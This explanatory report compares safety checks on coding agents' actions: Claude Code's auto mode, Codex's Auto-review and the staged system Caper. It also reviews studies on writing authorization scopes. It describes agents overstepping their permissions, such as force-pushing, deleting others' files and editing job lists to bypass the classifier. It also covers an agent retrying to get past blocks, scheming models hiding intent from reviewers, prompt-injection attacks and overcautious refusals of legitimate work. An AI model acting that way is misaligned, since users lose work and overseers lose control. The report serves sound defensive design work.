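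Attackers who adapt or keep trying can do much better. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) describes an attack on auto mode found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time. The attack tricks the agent into running harmful code from a downloaded archive. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the code.

Attackers were much more likely to succeed against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when they could try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that in a test with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models are much harder to fool. In a different test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in only 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, according to The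 Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Harm without hostile instructions

Even a detector that caught every injected instruction would miss attacks that contain no instructions, which Kim and colleagues call malicious data injection. For example, if a researcher asks an agent to pay an invoice that has a false account number, the agent will send the money to the wrong person.

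Many harmful actions involve no attacker. The "cancel my job" incident, for example, involved no hostile text. Prompt injection is only one of four reasons Anthropic lists for why an agent might do something dangerous. The others are overeager behavior, honest mistakes and a model that pursues goals of its own.

Honest instructions can cause trouble too. Suppose the server's administrator emails everyone, "Please delete old results by Friday." An agent that is sorting a researcher's mail might take this as a task and delete the only copy of a dataset. The screen should let the email through, because the researcher needs to know about the deadline. A separate check can decide whether to allow a deletion only when the agent proposes one.

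## Checking an action before it takes effect

An action check can evaluate what an agent is about to do, so it hardly matters whether the agent read a hostile email or misunderstood a legitimate one. This evaluation is difficult because the text of a command may reveal little about its effects.

Suppose a researcher asks the institute's agent to delete the files left over from the last build of an analysis program and compile the program again. The agent proposes this command:

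`make clean && make`

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two projects in which an agent proposes the same command. The command uses Make, a program that follows recipes in a project file called the Makefile, to run the recipe named "clean" and then, if that succeeds, build the program. In one project the recipe deletes only the folder of compiled files, but in the other it deletes the source code and the Git history. A check that receives only the request and the command can't distinguish the two projects.

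Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review and an experimental system called Caper would each handle this command differently.

### Auto mode: fixed rules, a quick answer, then reasoning

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. The researcher's command would go through these steps:

1. The harness compares the command with the operator's fixed rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule lets it through.
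2. If no rule matches, the harness lets read-only tools and most edits inside the project folder pass without a check. Running make is neither, so the command goes on to a model, the classifier.
3. The classifier answers with a single token, to block or to allow. Its instructions tell it to lean toward blocking.
4. If the answer is to allow, the command runs. Otherwise the classifier gets the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
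5. The harness runs the command or returns a refusal to the agent.

Most actions need only the quick answer, so the system runs the reasoning stage only on actions that the quick stage flags. When Anthropic tried the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff, the quick stage flagged 8.5% of acceptable calls, and the reasoning stage reduced this to 0.4%. The quick stage has to be the stricter of the two because the reasoning stage can clear a flagged call but never checks the calls that the quick stage lets through.

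For `make clean && make`, both stages would find that the command matches the request. The classifier's instructions tell it to judge a command by what it does, even if it looks harmless. If the agent had written the harmful recipe earlier in the session, that edit would be among the tool calls, and the classifier could connect it to the command. But if the recipe was already in the project, auto mode would probably allow the command in both projects. In one test by Wu and colleagues, the user asked for `make migrate` and auto mode allowed it, but the recipe also deleted three database tables.

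### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's rules file. It doesn't receive the agent's prose or the results of tool calls.

Anthropic leaves the agent's prose out of the classifier's input because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It leaves out tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. The classifier can often judge an action without either. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the institute's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still recognize the problem because sending passwords to an unknown address is unacceptable whatever the reason.

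Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it do worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and contains more of the agent's framing. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. Suppose the researcher writes "cancel my job", and the agent looks at the job list, finds that job 4187 belongs to the researcher, and proposes to cancel it. The classifier receives the request and the number, but not the list that connects them, so it can't determine whether the agent read the number or made it up. A strict classifier will block this valid cancellation, and a lenient one may let the agent cancel another group's job.

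Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts that the harness collects itself. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, Claude Code now runs `git status` before a command that could discard unsaved work, and passes the classifier the result. Operators can also write a hook that attaches a note to a tool result, and the classifier does receive that note. The institute could use such a hook to pass on each job's number and owner, but should leave out the job's name, because other groups choose those names and could put instructions in them.

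Sometimes the harness can require a clearer command. If the agent proposes to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and nothing in the transcript sets that variable, the classifier blocks the command because the transcript doesn't show which folder would be deleted. The agent can try again with the exact path written out.

When an agent delegates a task to a helper agent, auto mode checks the task before the helper starts, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. This separate check is needed because the helper receives the main agent's instructions in place of a user message, so any task would look authorized to a classifier that monitored only the helper.

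### Auto-review: a sandbox and a separate reviewer

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, relies first on a sandbox, an environment where the operating system limits what a program can do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a researcher's own computer can by default change files only in the current project and temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. Codex needs approval only to go beyond these limits.

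The make command stays within the sandbox's limits, so it runs immediately without review. With the harmful recipe, it would delete the source code. It should not be able to delete the Git history, because Codex's sandbox keeps that folder read-only even in a project the agent can otherwise change. The researcher could then restore the last committed version and lose only the changes made since.

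Cancelling a job is different, because the agent has to reach the server over the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what happens then:

1. The agent asks to run the command outside the sandbox.
2. The harness sends this request to the reviewer, a second Codex agent whose only task is to decide whether the action should run. The reviewer also receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results.
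3. If something is missing, the reviewer can look it up without changing anything, though it rarely does.
4. The reviewer weighs the risk against what the user has authorized. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorization from the user, and the policy forbids critical-risk actions.
5. The harness runs the command or returns the refusal with the reviewer's reasons.

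Unlike the classifier in auto mode, this reviewer could find the owner of job 4187 in the job list. But it also receives any hostile text in that list, along with the agent's own account of its work. The two companies made opposite choices, but they tested on different cases, so their results don't show which is better.

The reviewer is separate because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task. Trębacz and colleagues add that this separation also lets developers test, monitor and improve the approval policy without changing the agent.

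The sandbox keeps the number of reviews small. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

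OpenAI acknowledges that the same layout has limits. Testers misled the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees. They also write that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. An honest agent can do damage there too. If the only copy of a partner's data is in the project folder, the sandbox doesn't protect it, so the institute should keep such data outside any folder that the agent can change.

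Users can also accidentally undo the protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Python can run any program the agent writes, so this rule removes the boundary almost completely. Auto mode suspends such rules when a session enters it, though Anthropic concedes that its list of them will always be incomplete.

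### Caper: run the command first, then decide

Caper, which Wu and colleagues built, uses staging. It carries out each command in an environment that it can restore, and decides afterwards whether to keep the result. The agent already works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The make command would go through these steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads and changes, which connections it attempts and what it prints. The agent doesn't get the output yet.
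3. It condenses the recording into a short report. With the harmful recipe, the report would list the deleted source files and Git history.
4. A separate model, the approver, compares the report with the user's request and the conversation so far.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

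Caper would therefore allow the command in one project and block it in the other. It also avoids the problem of outdated approvals, because the approver has judged the exact changes that the container keeps.

The report has to be short because the raw recording is mostly routine. In one test, an agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The recording took up 165 kilobytes and the report took up 3.4. The report showed that the script had read a file of passwords, printed something and tried to connect to three outside addresses. The command alone would not have revealed any of this. The approver blocked the action.

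### How well Caper did

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two sets of tasks. The first set is 682 tasks from SABER, by Hu and colleagues, in which an agent gets a reasonable-looking request but can easily leak a password, delete data or weaken a security setting while carrying it out. Wu and colleagues built the second set from the earlier YoloFS tasks. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each dangerous task is paired with one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

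| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | SABER tasks completed without harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

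The harm rates of the six other systems ranged from 14.8% to 21.2% on SABER and from 35.3% to 94.1% on the tasks with hidden harm. A guardrail model called TS-Guard had the worst result, worse than having no approval step. On the tasks with hidden harm, it blocked 39% of all commands but stopped the harmful one in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. Perhaps it often stopped the agent from inspecting the tool first.

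The approver's accuracy depended on the report of observed effects. When it got only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When the same model first predicted the effects from the command and the files it refers to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver blocked the same share of twins. With the observed effects, it blocked one of the 102 twins. Being suspicious of every unfamiliar script also prevents harm, but researchers would soon switch off a check that blocked three out of five harmless ones.

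YoloFS, by Zhong and colleagues, shows why it matters who judges the effects. It also reports file changes after each command, but to the agent, which can undo them. A person reviews whatever changes remain at the end. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. On some SABER tasks, undoing came too late, because nobody can recall a password once the agent has sent it.

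Auto mode ran with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so 62.7% isn't the rate for the product that Anthropic sells. The comparison inside Claude Code is fairer because both checks used the same two models. Each system ran each task only once, and one false block in 102 twins is compatible with an actual false-block rate of about 5%. Wu and colleagues corrected errors in SABER's scoring, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0% against at least 16.0% for the other systems.

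It is less certain how often Caper would interrupt ordinary work. On SABER it blocked almost a quarter of all commands, and the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without approval. Many of those blocks were surely right, since every SABER task contains a trap. The twins are the only test of false blocks, and they all come from 13 small projects. The institute could run Caper on a few weeks of its own commands before letting it block anything.

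### What Caper costs, and where it stops working

The approver typically took 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without the report. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. A SABER task needed about ten approvals, which took nearly 40 seconds in all. Each task cost 1.9 cents in model fees, compared with 1.7 cents for the same approver without the report.

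A task with 200 shell commands would take about 12 minutes longer. If a researcher whose time costs 60 dollars an hour waited for it, the delay would cost about 6 cents per command, compared with about a tenth of a cent in fees for the approver. Caper would therefore suit the institute's overnight work much better than a session that someone is watching.

The more serious limit is that Caper can restore only what is inside the container. It cannot undo a cancelled job, a sent email or a posted page. Because the network is off, a trial run of the cancellation would fail, and the report would show only that the command tried to contact the server. Wu and colleagues suggest recording such requests and answering them with placeholders, so that the approver can see what the agent tried to send. But the approver would still be judging an action whose effect nobody has observed, and something else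 would have to send the real request afterwards. Downloads from approved sites cause less trouble because the files land in the container, and restoring it removes them.

Caper also checks only shell commands and leaves direct file edits to the harness. A program could detect the sandbox and behave well during the trial, or set up harm that happens a week later. An attacker could also split one harmful change across several commands that each look innocent. Neither set of tasks included any of these attacks. Cordon, described earlier, holds back all effects until it has validated the whole task, so it is better placed to notice a change split across commands. However, the agent then learns of a mistake only at the end and may have to redo a lot of work.

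Staging doesn't always require special software. The institute can have the agent build each new web page in a private copy of the site and run its checks on the finished page. It should then publish that same version, because a page rebuilt for publication may differ from the one that passed. Cancelling a job can't be staged in a similar way unless the server lets users pause a job first and cancel it later.

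### After a block

If a block ended the run, even a small rate of false blocks would be disruptive, so all three systems return the refusal to the agent and let it continue. Auto mode tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to try to get around the block. Codex gives the same instructions and tells the agent to stop and ask the user if it can't find a safer path. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials.

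In the test with `make migrate`, Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver blocked the command because it destroyed data that nobody had backed up. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database and ran only the script. The user got the migration and kept the three tables. A bare refusal might have led the agent to try the same recipe in another form.

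An agent that keeps trying may eventually get a harmful action past the check. Auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after twenty. Real attempts are not independent, since a check that has caught a danger once will often catch it again. But each refusal gives the agent more information, so limiting the number of attempts is sensible.

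Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and a person then has to decide. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Any approved action resets the count of denials in a row, so the second limit in each system is meant to catch an agent that mixes forbidden attempts with harmless actions.

In March, Anthropic wrote that an unattended run would end when it reached the limit, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false blocks from ending a long run, but it also gives a misguided agent unlimited attempts. For overnight work with access to the job scheduler, the institute would do better to have its own script end the run.

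People need a way to overrule a mistaken block without also allowing other actions. In Codex, a user can pick one denied action from a list and approve it for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Choosing between a rule, a model and a person

Fixed rules suit actions that are always acceptable or never acceptable. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the rules the company applies when its own staff use Codex, its coding agent. The agent can view code contributions and read server logs without approval. The network policy allows known addresses, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and blocks a public text-sharing site.

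A limit that must hold also belongs in a rule. If a researcher tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier will block pushes, but the instruction can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. A deny rule stays in place, but it matches the wording of a command, so a script that does the same thing may get past it. The strongest rules therefore limit the account or the sandbox instead, since an account without permission to delete backups can't delete them with any command.

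A model should decide whether to allow an action if the answer depends on context and a mistake would be tolerable. Running an unfamiliar project script is a good example, especially inside a container that the harness can restore. OpenAI advises operators who get too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a scratch folder the agent often needs, rather than teach the reviewer to approve everything.

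People should decide when a mistake would be serious and permanent, or when only they know what they meant. They can do this well only if the questions are rare. According to Anthropic, users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and gradually stop paying attention to them. At the institute, the division could look like this:

| Proposed action | Who decides | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
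| List jobs, or edit a file whose last version is in Git | A fixed rule allows it | A rule always gives one |
| Delete a backup | A fixed rule forbids it, and the account lacks permission | A rule always gives one |
| Run a project script | A model, after a trial run in a container | Discard the changes |
| Cancel a job that the scheduler lists as the researcher's | A model that knows the owner | Leave the job running |
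| Cancel another group's job, or delete the only copy of a dataset | A person | Don't do it |

### When the check gives no answer

The model that checks an action can time out, return an answer that the harness can't read, or be unavailable. The person who should approve the action may be asleep. The harness then has to either block the action, which is called failing closed, or run it unchecked, which is called failing open.

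Claude Code and Codex both fail closed. Claude Code denies an action if the classifier gives no verdict, and Codex doesn't run an action if the review fails or times out. Codex does tell the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, so the agent can reasonably try again later. Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks a person to approve certain drastic deletions, such as wiping the user's home folder. In the terminal, it also denies the deletion if nobody responds within two minutes.

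The institute's earlier figures support blocking posts while the check is down. Each unchecked post carries an expected, unrecoverable loss of 4 dollars. Blocking an acceptable post costs 2 dollars, or less if the post only has to wait until the check works again. For a file edit, the expected loss is a tenth of a cent, so stopping all edits during an outage would cost far more than it saves.

This comparison assumes that the check fails at random. An attacker may be able to make it fail, for instance by planting a text so long that the review runs out of time. The actions that go unchecked would then be much more dangerous than average. An outage can also affect many actions. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 120 calls during a 20-minute outage, and none of them is checked if the harness fails open. These are strong reasons to fail closed for irreversible actions,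 even if the average loss seems to favor failing open.

If the institute builds its own agent, it has to set up this check itself. OpenAI warns that applications built with its developer tools don't inherit Auto-review. For security work, it tells developers to block the action if the review times out or is unavailable. Staff can test this by switching off the checking model and asking the agent to post a harmless page to a test site. If the page appears, the system is allowing actions without review.

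Failing closed can cause harm when the blocked action is urgent. Suppose one of the institute's jobs is filling the shared disk and the agent can't cancel it because the reviewer is down. Other groups may lose their results while the agent waits. The harness should alert a person at once, and that person needs a way to cancel the job without the agent.

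## Telling the check what the user has authorized

An action check that correctly predicts a command's effects can still make the wrong decision, because the same command may be fine for one user and forbidden to another. When Anthropic examined harmful actions that auto mode's classifier had allowed, it found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had authorized. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server and can erase colleagues' work, and the classifier treated the user's request as permission. It could also treat earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

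Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording it tried made the classifier worse overall. The instructions already say to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. If general principles like these aren't enough, the check may need information about what the particular user has permitted.

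### What a permission has to specify

An authorization scope states which objects and which kinds of change the user has permitted. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its parts from an access-control model published by NIST, the US standards institute. An access decision depends on the action, the object and the environment (for example, a test system or one that other people rely on), as well as on who is asking. The request "Cancel my old jobs" specifies the action, but it only partly specifies the objects, because "old" is undefined, and it doesn't specify the environment.

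The researchers varied these three parts in 2,208 requests for routine work on servers and code, which they gave to five combinations of agent and model with approval prompts turned off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main cause of wrong targets. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared production system barely made the agents less likely to act. Agents therefore often guess, and a check that receives only the same vague request has little basis for judging the guess.

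A specific request makes it much easier for the check to determine what the user has authorized. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode blocked this because the request clearly covered only read access.

### A stress test with similar targets

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests whose limits were easy to overstep. The requests asked an agent to delete old Git branches, cancel stale jobs, restart unhealthy services or delete old stored files. For each of these four tasks, the requests combined four degrees of explicitness, four ways of identifying the target and two environments. One request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" (a ticket is an entry in a team's task list). A reference answer listed the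 jobs the agent could cancel and those it had to leave alone, some with almost the same name.

The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes:

| | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions, or 36.8%, were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier, and 51 of them were out of scope. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the lists directly. The institute's scheduler keeps its own job list, so editing a project file wouldn't cancel a job there. But an edit to a configuration file that controls a live service could do real damage.

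The stress test's 81.0% miss rate is far above the 17% Anthropic reported, but the two tests measured different things. Anthropic used 52 actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so a person had already noticed something wrong. The stress test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and counted edits that bypassed the classifier. Ji and colleagues say the rates aren't directly comparable. The institute shouldn't expect either rate in its own work, though the stress test is a better guide to what may happen when staff make vague requests about shared resources.

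The classifier also may not have been able to determine the right answers. The researchers say the reference answers mechanically apply the limits in each request. But in the broadest version, the user asks about "the stale jobs" without saying "my", and the reference answer still permits only the user's own jobs.

### The same tasks with the scope written down

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with the same 128 tasks and 244 cases that paired a banking or Slack task with a prompt injection. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (a coding agent from the developers of the Qwen models) on both sets, for a total of 1,116 runs.

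The three checks approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. Whether they blocked an action depended little on whether the user had permitted it. Codex blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of permitted ones, and Qwen Code blocked 20% and 31%. Claude Code blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of permitted ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. All 143 out-of-scope actions came from the operations tasks, so every block in the injection cases was a false one. In those cases, Claude Code blocked about 12% of actions, Codex 0.7% and Qwen Code 13%.

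The researchers then looked for the rule that each of the 143 actions had broken. In 132 cases, the rule appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the check approved the deletion.

To find out how much the missing rules mattered, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request and resubmitted the recorded actions without carrying them out. In the file task, the sentence permitted the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and to the "auth" component. It gave conditions and didn't list individual files. Because the checks don't always repeat their decisions, the researchers also resubmitted the original requests for comparison:

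| Product | Misses during the tasks | Misses on resubmission, original request | Misses with the scope sentence | False blocks, original request | False blocks with the scope sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stricter check usually misses less but blocks more acceptable work. Here both kinds of error fell, because the sentence gave the check reasons to allow some actions as well as to block others.

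The main limitation is that the researchers derived the sentences from the rules they used for grading. The results therefore show what a check can do with a complete and correct scope, and a researcher's hurried sentence would probably help less. Nobody tested partial or mistaken sentences. The samples are also small. Three evaluations of Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions gave 13, 10 and 16 misses, but this variation is too small to explain a drop from 16 misses to 2.

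*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a similar improvement with small models built to make such decisions. Adding examples to the policy raised the share of violations that OpenAI's decision model caught from 87.7% to 98.1% and lowered its false alarm rate from 3.0% to 1.1%. Eleven other models also improved on both measures, though the weakest caught only 65.5% of violations with examples.

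The scope sentence also changed what the agents did. Yang and colleagues ran the 128 tasks again with the sentence in the request, where both the agent and the check could read it. In 384 runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Without the sentence, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with an out-of-scope change. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. For Qwen Code it rose only from 21% to 49%, partly because the agent kept trying to save notes that it wasn't allowed to write. At the institute, a written scope might prevent more harm by guiding the agent than by improving the check.

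### Why stronger models and more context didn't reliably help

Using a stronger model for the check didn't reduce these misses, because a model can't apply a rule it hasn't been given. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests, without the scope sentence, to a stronger model from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35.

With the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses appeared to fall from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the classifier's reasoning stage, and because Claude Code fails closed, each refusal became a block. The refusals also raised false blocks on the injection tasks from 23 to 134 of 224 permitted actions. Anyone comparing checks should therefore count refusals and timeouts separately from decisions to block.

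More information about the targets didn't help much either. Across ten model settings, the average miss rate was 58% with the request and tool calls alone, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% when each target's owner and status were also included. The extra information reduced false blocks from 25% to 16%, but its effect on misses depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. Knowing that a job belongs to someone else is a reason to block its cancellation only if the user's permission is limited to their own jobs.

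Once the scope was explicit, adding tool outputs helped a lot. The scope sentence alone cut the average miss rate to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut it to 2%. The difference was greatest for job cancellations, because the command contains only a number. The checks missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations with the scope alone and 4% when they also had tool outputs. The institute's check therefore needs both the rule "only this researcher's jobs" and a record of who owns job 4187.

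Some of Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. In one run with the scope sentence, its reviewer gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because the action was small or reversible. This may be reasonable for a scratch file, but not for another group's job. An operator who wants ownership to settle the decision regardless of risk has to say so in the policy.

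### Rules that users write for themselves

If missing rules are the problem, operators could ask users to write them in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport, purchases and private data. Seven actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

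One group of participants approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, a model allowed 8 of the actions and left the participant to decide on the other 10, which included all 7 excessive ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest excessive actions, about 40%, against 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. Only the difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules explain much of the result, because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which put off the decision until the assistant asked. Participants then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead,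 133 had a person's approval.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Every participant in the third group asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many people would welcome such a call. A user who approves an action authorizes it, even if the original task didn't include it. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake, so they may have been more relaxed than they would be at home.

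The study is still a warning against relying on "ask". Every private-data action in the simulation was excessive, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything necessary, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. They didn't know which requests would come, and "ask" must have seemed the safe choice. Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would do and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones. The institute has an advantage because its staff can look through last month's tool calls before they write any rules.

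### Permission that depends on other records

Whether an action is authorized sometimes depends on a fact in the organization's records, as well as on the user's request and written policy. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks of this kind. Each task has two versions that differ, with rare exceptions, only in one fact that the agent has to look up. In one example, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy allows this only if someone has verified the recipient, and in one version nobody has. An agent succeeds only if it does the work in the version where the request is authorized and causes no harm in the other.

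The best of 11 model configurations, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 59.8% of the time, and Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 59.3% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. Gemini 4 Neon never carried out a forbidden payment or other change, but in about a third of the unauthorized versions it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. Across all the models, such premature reads made up 78.3% of the violations. Only 9.3% of the violations were wrong decisions by an agent that had already found the necessary facts.

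A short checklist solved most of the problem in a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records. Each checklist used about 60 words to name the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether they were met. Success rates for the four models tested rose from 30.6–86.1% without the checklist to 97.2–100% with it. The set is small, and only one model's improvement was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The checklists were also specific to each task, so someone had to know in advance which conditions mattered.

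Many harnesses allow every read-only action. That rule would have allowed all the premature reads in DeputyBench, although the benchmark tests agents rather than the guardrails around them. If a partner's agreement permits only two named researchers to open a dataset, the institute should require authorization to open it. The policy should identify the list of approved researchers and require a lookup before the agent opens the data.

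### Writing the policy

These results suggest a way to write a scope that a check can apply:

1. Name the permitted objects by a property that someone can look up, such as a date or a folder. "Old" and "unimportant" are not properties of this kind.
2. Name the owner, even if it seems obvious.
3. Name the environment, for example the test queue or the public website.
4. Name the kind of change. Permission to cancel a job doesn't include permission to delete its results.
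5. List what the agent must never do, whatever the user asks.
6. Treat silence as no permission. If the scope doesn't cover an action, the agent leaves things as they are and asks.

Suppose a researcher with the account name "amara" tells the institute's agent, "cancel my old jobs". The full policy for this request could be:

```
Objects:      jobs submitted before November 1, 2026
Owner:        account "amara"
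Environment:  test queue on the shared server
Change:       cancel the job and keep its files
Never:        cancel another account's job, delete results,
              change the scheduler's settings
Otherwise:    not permitted; leave the job running and ask
```

The institute can write most of this once, including the owner rule, the list of forbidden actions and the last line. Amara only has to supply the date and the queue. The agent can suggest both, but she should confirm them before they take effect, or the agent would be setting its own limits.

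Now suppose the agent proposes to cancel four jobs with one command, `scancel 4187 4191 4203 4230`. With only the request, a lenient check would probably allow the whole command and a strict one would block it. With the policy and the scheduler's records, the check can decide on each job:

| Job | Scheduler's record | Lenient check with only the request | Check with the policy and the records |
|---|---|---|---|
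| 4187 | amara, test queue, October 12 | Allow | Allow |
| 4191 | another group, test queue, October 12 | Allow | Block, wrong owner |
| 4203 | amara, main queue, October 20 | Allow | Block, wrong queue |
| 4230 | amara, test queue, November 28 | Allow | Block, too recent |

The check blocks the command and gives its reasons. The agent tries again with job 4187 alone, and the check allows it. Amara's word "my" already excluded job 4191, but the check needed the scheduler's record to determine that the job wasn't hers. For the other two blocked jobs, it also needed the date and the queue from the policy.

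Amara may have wanted job 4203 cancelled too. Treating silence as no permission will sometimes block actions the user wanted, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often an agent would have to stop and ask. In this case the mistake does little harm, because the job keeps running until Amara answers. If the same question keeps coming up, she can add the main queue to her policy.

A short script can do this check without a model by comparing an owner, a queue and a date. A model is more useful for scopes that are hard to reduce to fields like these, such as "correct typos on the project page but don't change any findings".

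### Putting the policy into a product

Claude Code accepts this kind of policy as ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes an environment section, which tells the classifier what servers and storage locations the organization trusts, and three lists of rules: "hard deny" rules, "soft deny" rules and exceptions. Nothing the user says can override a "hard deny" rule. A listed exception overrides a "soft deny" rule, and so does a user's request that describes the exact action. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" therefore authorizes a force-push, while a general request to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

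The institute could list cancelling other groups' jobs under "hard deny" and cancelling jobs in the main queue under "soft deny". But a model has to interpret both rules, so the harness's fixed deny rules should still cover anything that must never happen.

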